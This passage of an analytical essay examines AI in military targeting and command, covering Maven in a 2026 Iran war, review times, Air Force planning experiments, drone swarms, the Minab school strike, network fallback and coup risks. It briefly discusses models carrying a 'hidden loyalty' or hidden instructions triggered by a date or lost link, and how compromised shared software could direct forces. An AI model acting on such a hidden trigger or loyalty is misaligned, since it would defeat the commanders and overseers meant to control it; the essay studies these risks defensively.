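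American forces have used much of this sequence in war. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven in Operation Epic Fury to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them.

### Four measures of human involvement

The coastal force's headquarters could describe its human steps with four figures:

- Human decisions per order are the points at which a person must agree before an order can go out.
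- Time per decision runs from the moment a reviewer sees a case until the reviewer decides it.
- The rejection share is the percentage of the software's recommendations that people refuse or substantially change.
- The machine-sent share is the percentage of orders that software sends without a person approving or sending that particular order.

The machine-sent share of orders differs from automated tasking reach, which counts the shooters that would act on a machine-sent order. A force might have an automated tasking reach of 100% and a machine-sent share of zero because its officers choose to send every order themselves.

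The number of human decisions per order should be reported with the number of different people who make them. Suppose each order requires the agreement of an analyst, a weapons officer, a lawyer and a commander. If headquarters lets one officer make all four decisions at one screen, the number of decisions stays the same, but a plotter has to recruit only one person instead of four. Maven makes it easier to combine roles in this way. Before Maven, Stanley said, people were "literally moving detections left and right" between separate systems. They mostly passed information along, but each of them saw the target and could have raised a doubt.

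### Twenty people in place of 2,000

The finding that about 20 people using Maven could match an Iraq-war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The ratio of 100 to one probably overstates how much labor the software saves. The 20 are the people in the new cell, while the 2,000 seem to include everyone who supported the old one. The new cell also depended on people outside it, such as the engineers who maintained Maven and the analysts who prepared intelligence. An exercise is also less confusing than a war, and its planners know roughly what the participants will face. But even if the true ratio were ten to one, far fewer people would see each target before the order went out.

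The corps aimed to do more than match the old cell. Probasco's study says it wanted to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each to attack or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which might be enough to dismiss a burnt-out tank but hardly enough to establish who is inside a building.

The strike figures from the war with Iran allow a rougher calculation. The first day's 1,000 targets work out to one every 86 seconds. The total that Harper reports averages 342 a day over 38 days, or about one every four minutes. These intervals don't measure the time spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners could have reviewed some targets weeks earlier. If 20 people had been on duty around the clock and prepared every target that day, they could have given each one about 29 minutes of work at the first rate and 84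 minutes at the second. With 200 people, the time would be ten times as long. Outsiders can't tell whether review was hurried unless the Pentagon publishes the number of reviewers.

The share of suggested targets that people rejected is just as uncertain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a language model in Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If that count were separate from the 1,000 targets struck, people would have accepted nearly everything the model suggested. More likely, journalists have used the same round number for both the targets suggested and the targets struck.

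In Katrina Manson's book on Maven, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which used to run much of the project, estimated that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a fivefold gain. If the two gains multiply, a staff that once handled 20 targets a day could handle 1,000. But a faster staff can run out of targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites a report that by July the head of Central Command had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

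### What became faster?

In his May 2026 testimony to Congress, Stanley said that Maven and the War Data Platform had compressed "targeting timelines from days into seconds". On the next page, he said that the time needed to "synchronize targeting" across Central Command's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". These statements must refer to different things, since a process that takes hours to coordinate cannot be finished in seconds. The first could describe how long the software takes to find an object and assemble the data about it, and the second how long several staffs take to agree on who will strike what and when.

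Other published claims start and stop the clock elsewhere.

| Claimed change | What the clock seems to measure |
|---|---|
| Days to seconds (Stanley) | "Targeting timelines", which he doesn't define |
| Weeks to hours (Stanley) | Coordinating targeting across a region |
| Hours or days to minutes (Semafor) | Planning strikes in Maven |
| Hours to "minutes or less" (DefenseScoop) | The path from sensor to shooter |

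The third claim comes from Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had published a more modest version of the first claim, saying that AI could cut unspecified "processes" from hours or days to seconds. None of these claims separates approval, the step that matters most for human control, from the other steps.

Software can save a lot of time without reducing human judgment. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software removed all the collecting from a 24-hour job, the analysis would still take 43 minutes, and the job would be 33 times faster with no less analysis. Cutting the job to seconds would mean shortening the analysis itself or handing it to the software.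 Cukor's percentages were surely a rough impression, but an official who claims that the whole process takes "seconds" should explain which of these happened.

### AI planners in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has compared people and software more directly, in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, companies get about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, such as matching a weapon to a target.

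Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that AI tools in the 2025 DASH 2 experiment made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without them. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and the U.S. Air Force judged the software to be as accurate as people.

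That is about 300 solutions per problem. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes for a single problem and almost 17 hours for the full hour's output. In practice, software has to cut the list to a handful before anyone looks at it. A commander who picks from five options still makes a real choice, but only after software has removed the other 295.

Robert Claude, a Space Force general, said some of the solutions also had subtle errors, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that he expected a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future". TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the service's enthusiastic press release.

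DASH 3 followed that September. Seven teams of developers worked with American, Canadian and British operators on courses of action, which are whole sequences of moves such as a bomber's route with the refuelling and jamming to support it. The results in Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, look decisive:

| | People | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
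| Share viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% |

The comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human performance, so the average tool presumably did worse. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training does not usually cover this kind of scenario, which put the people at a disadvantage. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers added closed airfields and delays by hand. Weather had caused the kind of error that Claude described after DASH 2, so DASH 3 was a weak test of whether developers had fixed it. The organisers reported no hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact). One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that she could build on.

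All these tools advise, and people make the final decision, but human approval becomes harder to keep meaningful as the advice improves. If a tool is right 97% of the time on problems where its reviewers are right 48% of the time, the reviewers have good reason to defer to it. They may then stop looking closely and miss the 3% it gets wrong.

The first joint sprint, called MASH, ran for two weeks in May 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) quotes the sprint's director as saying that early trends again showed much faster decisions, though analysis was still under way in July. A Taiwanese report, *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (商傳媒, 2026), cites one captain, speaking only of his own team, who said it completed five or six tasks in an hour with the tools, compared with one before.

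The design of MASH is more informative than the captain's figure. Developers built tools to identify potential targets, match capabilities to them, and generate courses of action. The Air Force's research laboratory supplied another tool to let different companies' programs work together. If the output of one step passes straight to the next, people no longer have to transfer it, and the remaining human decision moves to the end, where the officer sees a finished plan.

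### AI agents and drone swarms

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, so it could perform such a sequence by itself. Stanley told Congress that the Pentagon had deployed over 60,000 agents through its general portal, GenAI.mil. But the uses he described were all advisory, such as answering questions about the law of armed conflict.

Agent Network, one of the "pacesetting projects" in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, covers work from planning campaigns to carrying out the kill chain. The Pacific command helps to lead it, and European Command is developing its own "Agentic Warfighting" initiative for decision-making and process automation. The public descriptions emphasise support for decisions, which would make the agents advisers, but process automation could also include sending orders. How much human action remains between detection and order will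 depend on the permissions each agent receives. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force's plans for agents will require new permissions, doctrine and training.

No operator can steer 50 drones separately, so the software that runs a swarm has to send each one its orders to move. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a prize competition, worth up to $100 million, for software that would turn a commander's plain-language instructions into orders for many uncrewed vehicles. Another pacesetting project, Swarm Forge, is testing what Stanley calls "semi-autonomous" swarms. In Pentagon policy, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. If Stanley meant that, the software would send the orders to move, but a person would still choose what to attack.

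Movement orders and attack orders need separate counts. Suppose an operator tells a swarm of 50 drones to search a valley. The software sends 600 movement orders and recommends six attacks, and the operator approves each attack. The machine-sent share is 100% for movement and 0% for attacks. A combined share of 99% would sound alarming even though the operator approved every attack, and reporting only the attack share would leave out the 600 orders the software sent.

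Most questions about the laws of war concern the attacks. But a coup could rely heavily on the other 600 orders, since drones that surround a parliament may never need to fire.

| System | What it does | Advice or orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | Finds targets, ranks weapons, sends strike orders | Advises, then transmits a user's order |
| DASH and MASH tools | Propose weapons and plans in experiments | Advise |
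| GenAI.mil agents | Search documents and answer questions | Advise |
| Agent Network | Supports planning and battle management | Advises, with its permissions to send orders unclear |
| Swarm Forge | Develops drones that act together | Probably orders movement, with a person selecting targets |
| Software sought in the prize competition | Turns one instruction into many orders | Gives orders after a person's instruction |

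### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. Early reports put the toll at 175 or more. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The public version of events comes mostly from unnamed officials, who may want to protect themselves or their programmes.

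Several reports agree that the intelligence was old. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Years earlier, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note, but The Decoder reports that investigators found it went unread because the relevant systems did not exchange data. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old pictures with new ones.

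The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that the platform for developing targets had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said officials ignored the warnings for "expediency".

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the Minab strike. Semafor's sources blamed people. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the inquiry. None of these accounts describes a program ordering the strike by itself. If they are right, the human approval step existed and failed, partly because reviewers lacked a fact that someone else in the same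 armed forces had written down.

Afterwards, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff must also do more to refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. These changes should catch some errors that tired people would miss, though Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. The changes also give Maven a larger part in both proposing and checking targets, so a flaw or hidden loyalty in it could affect both. A second supplier's software, using separate data, would be a more independent check.

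### Does approval amount to control?

The Pentagon says that Maven doesn't select or remove targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. The reports on Minab are consistent with this, but they also show that a commander can have full authority to refuse a target and still have no practical way to learn that it is a school.

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". Neither gave a measured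 time per decision, which cannot be calculated from the strike rates alone.

A 2023 Pentagon directive requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify how many decisions a person must make or the minimum time for making them. A single approval could comply whether it covers one missile or a swarm of 50 drones.

Keeping a person in the process also helps little if that person sees only what the software supplies. Keating (2026) argues this in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, drawing on a CNN report about false AI intelligence on a Chinese ship during the war with Iran. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who recognised a false missile alarm in 1983, had reason to doubt his computer, but an officer whose map, intelligence summary and recommended strike all come from one platform may have nothing to compare them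 with.

People also make deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing tasks may lead to the same error faster. He thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

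*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, studied the first uses of Maven in Somalia. Civilian harm rose, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that Maven made those strikes more precise, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, because commanders may have changed the number or type of strikes in the same period.

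Staffing in the exercises and the ignored warnings at Minab both fit Fujimoto and Benz's forecast that human supervision will become impractical. The reforms after Minab do not fit it, because Central Command responded to the disaster by adding review. But by then the pace had fallen from its peak in the opening days, and a country that feared defeat might not add review.

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that automation will go that far. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and argues that machine learning automates mainly prediction. A forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable, and war makes both hard to obtain. He describes eight conditions under which machine learning works well,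 including large sets of examples, clear goals, rapid feedback and a stable problem. War seldom meets them, because enemies change their methods, data from one war may not fit the next, and governments disagree about what they are fighting for.

The Iran campaign supports part of this argument. Bad data contributed to the worst known error, and Feldstein's main complaint is also about judgment, since he says leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. But Lindsay also wrote that war at machine speed was "just 10 years away, and it always will be". Three years later, American forces were using AI to prepare hundreds of strikes a day. He had allowed for such cases, since he expected military AI to work on stable, well-defined problems. An air campaign against a country that American intelligence had studied for decades fits that description better than most wars do. His account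 of AI as prediction is more out of date, because agents can now carry out several steps of a task.

His argument is even less reassuring about coups, because the conditions he finds missing in war are often present at home. A government has accurate maps of its own capital, records of its officials, and years of data on traffic and telephone use. The buildings a plotter wants to seize are fixed and easy to find. Software that performs badly against a foreign army might therefore direct drones quite well around a familiar city.

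### Testing whether people would refuse

An armed force could measure how good its reviewers are, but it would need to know more than the share of recommended targets they reject. Suppose Maven recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Careful reviewers reject exactly those 100, while careless ones reject 50 of the wrong targets and 50 of the right ones. Both groups reject 10% of the targets, but the careless group approves 50 attacks on the wrong places.

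The share of recommendations that reviewers should reject depends on how good the recommendations are. According to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. At 60%, reviewers should have been correcting about four labels in ten. Newer models are presumably much better, so a low rejection rate today could mean either good software or inattentive reviewers. Planting known errors among the recommendations in an exercise would help distinguish the two. If reviewers caught 95 of 100 planted errors with ten minutes for each target but only 40 with one minute, commanders would know how many more errors reviewers miss when they work faster.

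Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that people should be able to audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. For each order, a useful log would record what the software recommended, what the reviewer saw and for how long, and whether the reviewer opened any of the evidence behind the recommendation. Investigators would also need a copy that neither the commander nor the supplier could edit.

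Catching mistakes is a different skill from refusing to take part in a crime. An officer who misses an outdated label on a building in Iran might still recognise that an order to strike the national parliament is unlawful. But a plotter could disguise that order, for example by marking the building as captured by terrorists, or send each officer only a harmless-looking part of the plan. An exercise could test both skills by mixing openly unlawful orders with others that can be recognised as unlawful only by checking the data. It could then record how many officers refuse and whether the shooters hold fire after a refusal.

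## Can forces keep working when the network or the shared layer fails?

Indicators of integration should include fallback, meaning whether units can keep fighting without the shared system. If a coastal battery's map, radio and firing program all belong to that system, an officer who rejects it has to give up defending the coast, and few officers would do that on mere suspicion. If units can ignore the shared layer or do without it, whoever controls it has less power over them than the number of connected launchers suggests.

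Fallback combines two abilities, and a unit may have only one of them. A unit can work while disconnected if it has its own sensors, maps and supplies, and permission to use its weapons. It can refuse a bad order if its people or software can recognise one and are free to act on it. One coastal battery might be able to fight alone for a month but fire at any target headquarters names whenever the link is up, so a plotter could use it. Another might check every order by telephone but have no radar of its own, so a plotter could disable it by cutting a cable.

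### Jamming that looks like a fault

An enemy can jam a radio link by transmitting noise on its frequencies, although some links, such as Link 16, resist this. Units prepare with a PACE plan, which lists a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency means of communication. A brigade's plan might start with satellite internet and end with a messenger on a motorcycle.

The US Army's 4th Infantry Division had to use such plans in spring 2026 at Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado that tested the prototype of NGC2, the Army's new command network. *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026) describes a small box that engineers inserted into vehicles' communications cables to imitate the loss of low-orbit satellites and mobile phone networks without transmitting anything that could disturb civilians. The opposing force also had 11 cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers, according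 to Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces*.

Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the opposing force, said partial jamming helped him more than a complete shutdown, because a brigade that knows it has lost a link will find a way around it. In one case, soldiers whose links were only weakened decided that their equipment was faulty, so they spent their time troubleshooting and left their counter-jamming gear unused.

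An announced drill would not test whether soldiers can notice interference, only whether they can cope with it, since soldiers who know the network is off go straight to their backups. The Army is developing algorithms within NGC2 to tell users whether they are facing a fault or a jammer. These should help against an outside enemy, but if someone had compromised NGC2 itself, its warnings might be unreliable.

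*Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay on human control, cites Stuxnet as an example of such a silent failure. The cyberattack damaged Iranian centrifuges while their operators' screens showed normal readings. The essay argues that armed forces need people skilled enough to notice when a machine's performance degrades, whatever its display shows.

### When Starlink stopped

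Ukrainian forces communicate through thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. At 10:41 p.m. on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that a Starlink executive blamed a failure of internal software that ran the core network. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink back online overnight* (2025), Brovdi said that service returned between about 12:35 and 1:05 a.m. and that the whole outage lasted 150 minutes.

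Crews kept flying combat missions without live video and used strike drones for reconnaissance. Another drone commander told Reuters that his unit had postponed several operations. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company's software gathers video from thousands of drone crews, said that without the internet the ability to fight was "practically gone". Brovdi's account of that night is less drastic, but the outage lasted only two and a half hours. A unit can put off an attack for that long, so the outage is weak evidence of how units would manage for a week. In September another failure affected the whole front, and service began to return about half an hour after Brovdi reported it, according to Komersant's *Starlink fails again at the frontline*.

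Russian units, which had been using Starlink without permission, faced a longer disruption. On 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. The investigative outlet The Insider reports that command posts lost their video feeds and fell back on radios that the Ukrainians could monitor, or on slow and expensive Russian satellite internet. Colonel Ants Kiviselg, the head of Estonian military intelligence, said the cut-off had disrupted command, orders to fire and coordination between units, but that he could not say the chain of command had collapsed. Ukrainian troops were still advancing two weeks later, although the newsletter Trench Art, which quotes Kiviselg, also blames new Kremlin restrictions on the messaging apps that Russian soldiers used.

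SpaceX had no authority over Russian forces, but within days it made the Russian army slower and easier to overhear. A count of terminals would have shown that the army depended on SpaceX, but not how much harm losing the service would do, because that depended on the quality of the backups. Ukraine's forces also rely on SpaceX, and Reuters reported that its owner, Elon Musk, ordered a cut in coverage over parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2022.

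### Drones over the data centres

Software that runs in a commercial cloud also depends on physical data centres. Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three "availability zones". If one data centre fails, others in its zone take over. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that the zones have their own buildings and are some distance apart, but all within 100 kilometres of one another. That spacing is a sensible precaution against a fire or a power cut, but drones can easily reach several sites in one raid.

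On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Two of the three zones in the Emirati region went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Accounts differ on how far the effects spread. Chan, writing two days later, called the disruption localised and limited, while Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, described regional and global disruption. The later account may include effects on customers that were not yet clear in March. Both accounts are consistent with a weakness in the usual backup arrangements, which assume that most of the other sites are still working.

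According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the American armed forces used Amazon's cloud to run the unclassified version of Claude, but did not disclose whether the strikes had affected their operations.

In May, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress about the strikes and described plans for computing centres of three sizes. The largest would use 100 megawatts or more and train models on federal land. Regional centres of at least ten megawatts would adapt those models for particular commands. The smallest, which he called "data centers in a box", would use up to one megawatt and analyse drone footage and signals in places with no connection.

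Stanley's office was already placing Maven-linked servers with forward units, and he did not present them as a response to the strikes. The servers supply headquarters with data, but his testimony doesn't make clear whether they would keep running Maven if the link failed.

### Local computers and orders given in advance

The Army designed NGC2 to work with or without a cloud connection, according to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026). In principle, a server in a vehicle can hold the maps, data and models that a unit needs. But its information about the battlefield starts to go out of date as soon as the link fails. A moving truck's position may be useless within minutes, while a map of bridges could stay accurate for months. Two disconnected batteries may also attack the same ship because neither knows what the other is doing.

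Commanders can reduce this problem by delegating authority before they lose contact. The coastal headquarters might allow each battery to fire on warships in its own sector for 24 hours after the link fails, and only in self-defence after that. A crew can interpret such an instruction when something unexpected happens, but a drone needs a rule in its software, such as to land, return to base, circle or continue its mission.

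Whoever writes the rule for what drones do when they lose contact influences what the fleet does when nobody can send it orders. If every drone lands, a plotter with enough jammers can ground the government's drones and use a few loyal ones, much as Davidson imagined a loyal 10% winning while the rest did nothing. If the drones continue their mission, nobody can call them back.

Tests have so far only partly shown how well NGC2 copes with such failures. GAO reports that Army evaluators found its radios and satellite links resilient in early 2026, though the event had not fully stressed them. The evaluators left it to later events to test how the shared data would hold up when the connection to the cloud was poor.

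In July about 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 to the Mojave Desert for Project Convergence Capstone 6. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026) reports that equipment overheated and lost its connection fairly often, and that soldiers kept some antennas working by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Borgeson's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (2026) reports that the Army was still developing its simulation of complex network disruption, so the exercise was a better test of heat than of a sophisticated attack on the network.

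Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that some soldiers kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards gave them an unplanned fallback, which may disappear as they get used to the tablets. Units also hand in older equipment when they receive the new baseline, including a network that the Army began fielding in 2004, and GAO describes a 30-month plan to replace such systems. The new equipment offers more routes for a message, so units may be better able to keep working through jamming. However, a fault in the shared software may become harder to work around over the same 30 months, because fewer units will have anything else to use.

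### One model in many places

Local copies of a model help a force keep working when it loses its network link, but they don't protect it from faults in the model. The coastal force's ten batteries illustrate this difference.

| Arrangement | If the link to headquarters fails | If the model is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One model at headquarters | No battery can use it | Staff switch it off in one place |
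| A copy of it at every battery | All ten keep working | Staff must reach ten copies, some of them cut off |
| Copies, and crews who can fire without them | All ten keep working | Each crew can switch off its copy and carry on |

The better a unit works while disconnected, the longer it can take to recall a faulty model. Suppose headquarters discovers a hidden loyalty in the model its ten batteries use, and four of them are out of contact. It can warn the other six immediately. If the four can operate alone for ten days, they may keep trusting the model for that long unless someone drives out to tell them.

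Disconnection also stops a plotter from sending new orders or updates to a battery. But a hidden instruction might take effect without a message, for example on a certain date or when the link fails.

The essay on limits to automated systems compares cyberattacks with human treachery. Some Afghan soldiers turned on the Americans they served with, but each attack stayed local, while a cyberattack could corrupt many machines at once. The contrast is somewhat weaker for coups, because soldiers copy one another once they think the plotters are winning. But each soldier still has to hear the news and decide, which gives the other side time to respond.

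Separate control of updates can make local copies safer. NATO keeps its version of Maven on its own servers and controls every revision, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. It can therefore hold back an update that the Pentagon has already installed, although a flaw in Palantir's original code could still reach both. DefenseScoop reported on a proposed Pentagon office that would run Maven together with the Edge Data Mesh. That office would reduce this separation by putting more local equipment under one management.

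### The 2025 security review

To refuse a false order, a unit must be able to tell it from a real one. That is much easier if the system limits what each user can do and records who did what. In September 2025, the NGC2 prototype did not limit users' actions or record them.

Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, wrote in an internal memo of 5 September that "we cannot control who sees what". The Army also could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log this access. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 severe vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still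 needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an adversary might gain lasting, undetected access and that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025).

The memo mainly concerned access to secrets, and nothing in the published extracts indicates that a user could have ordered a gun to fire. But the same weaknesses would be serious in a system that carried orders, because an officer could not trace a strange order and an investigator would find no record of it afterwards.

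Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that reviewers had found no vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review had helped the programme office and the supplier find and reduce vulnerabilities. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports Garciga's statement that they had acted at once and Chiulli's complaint about a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Garciga and Chiulli could both be right. A prototype is supposed to reveal problems early, but soldiers were already using this one in live-fire training.

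By July 2026 the Army had much more insight into the software. Security teams were scanning code continuously, and officials told Axios that they had excluded suppliers who could not meet the requirements. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it automatically while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. The cyber teams at Ivy Mass had also looked for gaps in the network and spoofed Wi-Fi passwords, though Breaking Defense does not report how many of their attacks succeeded. This is good evidence that the Army fixed its lack of monitoring, but weaker evidence on access, because a tool that detects a misbehaving program may not detect an improper order from an authorised user.

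Automatic isolation is a kind of fallback, since the other applications can keep running. But it also gives whoever controls the monitoring tools another way to disable software, because they could remove a sound application from every unit by labelling it suspicious.

### Four measures of fallback

An armed force could report its fallback with four figures:

- Disconnected endurance is the share of shooters that can still do a stated task after an hour, a day and a week without the shared layer.
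- Manual readiness is the share of crews that have recently done the task by hand, using equipment they still have.
- Independent confirmation is the share of orders that a recipient can check through a channel with different software, credentials and operators.
- Recognition time runs from the start of interference or false data until the unit identifies it.

Endurance needs two separate tests, because a single figure for "resilience" would not show which kind of failure a force can withstand. In one test, the testers cut the links but leave each unit its local software. In the other, they leave the links up and switch off the shared software everywhere. If 90 of the coastal force's 100 launchers still work after a day without links, but only 15 after a day without the shared software, the force is well prepared for jamming but poorly for a compromised model.

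A manual procedure is of little use if nobody has practised it. The essay on limits to automated systems recommends keeping more stand-alone equipment and training crews to navigate, communicate and fight without computer networks. This takes money and time, and Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* expresses doubt that the American services will keep digital and analogue weapons side by side. A force that cannot afford both everywhere might, for example, keep manual equipment only in the two of its ten batteries that are nearest the capital.

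Backups must also be separate from the systems they back up. Responsible Statecraft describes an F-35 that crashed in South Carolina in 2023 after a single electrical fault had disabled its radios, transponder, navigation system and helmet display. The four routes in a PACE plan can have a similar weakness. If the same program writes the message sent over every route, a false order will be as convincing by emergency radio as by satellite. A call to a duty officer who has seen the original decision is a better check, provided the officer isn't relying on the same program's output.

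Confirming an order takes time that a ship under missile attack doesn't have. A force could exempt self-defence and require confirmation for the orders that would matter most in a coup, such as moving troops into the capital. In unannounced drills with planted false orders, testers should record the real orders that crews delayed or refused as well as the false ones they obeyed, because a crew that distrusts everything is also easy to paralyse. Brasher's jammers succeeded at Ivy Mass by making soldiers doubt their own equipment.

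Strong fallback also creates a political risk, because a battery that can fight for a month without headquarters can defy a lawful government for that long. Its commander would still have only ten launchers, though, and would have to persuade other commanders to join.

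## What do the same indicators show for other armed forces?

Other armed forces also have to decide how much their units should depend on a shared system. China plans a single network under central command. Ukraine started with a map for soldiers at the front and has been adding command functions to it. NATO bought its own copy of an American product, and Britain has promised a targeting system for 2027. The same questions apply to each: how much of the force is connected, whether the system carries orders or only data, who controls the software, and how units would fight without it.

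### China's plans and its fielded systems

Multi-Domain Precision Warfare is the core operational concept of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), whose writers began to discuss it in 2021. The Pentagon's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), describes the concept only "as envisioned". A network would connect sensors, communications and headquarters across the services and put joint forces under a centralised command. AI would help commanders find weak points in the American military system, and the PLA would concentrate its power against them. Exovera's *The PLA’s Use of Multi-Domain Mesh Networks* (2025) compares this to the American effort that became CJADC2 and adds that AI is meant to match each target with the best-placed weapon.

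A force built to this plan could have a very wide tasking reach, because centralisation is part of the design. But Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, also finds support in PLA texts for the "subjective initiative" of front-line commanders. She thinks the PLA is training for a mixture of central command of joint operations and more freedom at lower levels in some missions.

In 1973 Premier Zhou Enlai set up a pilot project to automate command in China's missile force, and the military leadership extended the work to the whole force in 1978. The services ended up with separate systems that shared little. To fix this, a military research institute began work in 2003 on the Integrated Command Platform, which took six years to develop. It stores information and passes it between units and services. By the early 2020s, according to Indian Military Review, China was fielding it to units at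 several levels of command. No public figure exists for the share of units that have it, or for the number of launchers that would act on an order sent through it.

Changes in organisation are easier to confirm. In January 2016 China set up permanent joint operations command centres, one under the Central Military Commission, the body through which the Communist Party runs the armed forces, and one in each of the five regional theatre commands. The Eastern Theatre's centre led two large exercises around Taiwan in 2024, the first of which included coast guard ships. The exercises are good evidence that one headquarters can direct forces from several organisations, but much weaker evidence of automation, since a large staff could have written every order by hand.

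Claims about the newest technology need more caution. In June 2025 an expert told Chinese state television that a Type 055 destroyer and a KJ-600 radar aircraft had shared targets in real time. Exovera infers that radar aircraft and drones could help a hypersonic missile hit a target 1,500 kilometres away. A television interview is weak evidence of how many ships can routinely share targets this way. Other parts of the network have barely been built. For example, China plans a constellation of 2,800 computing satellites, but the first launch, in May 2025, carried only 12.

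Purchasing documents show what the PLA was still looking for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 airborne machines at once over distances of more than 200 miles. As with other swarms, the software would probably have to issue at least the movement orders. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, not equipment for the whole force. The documents are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check its reading of them.

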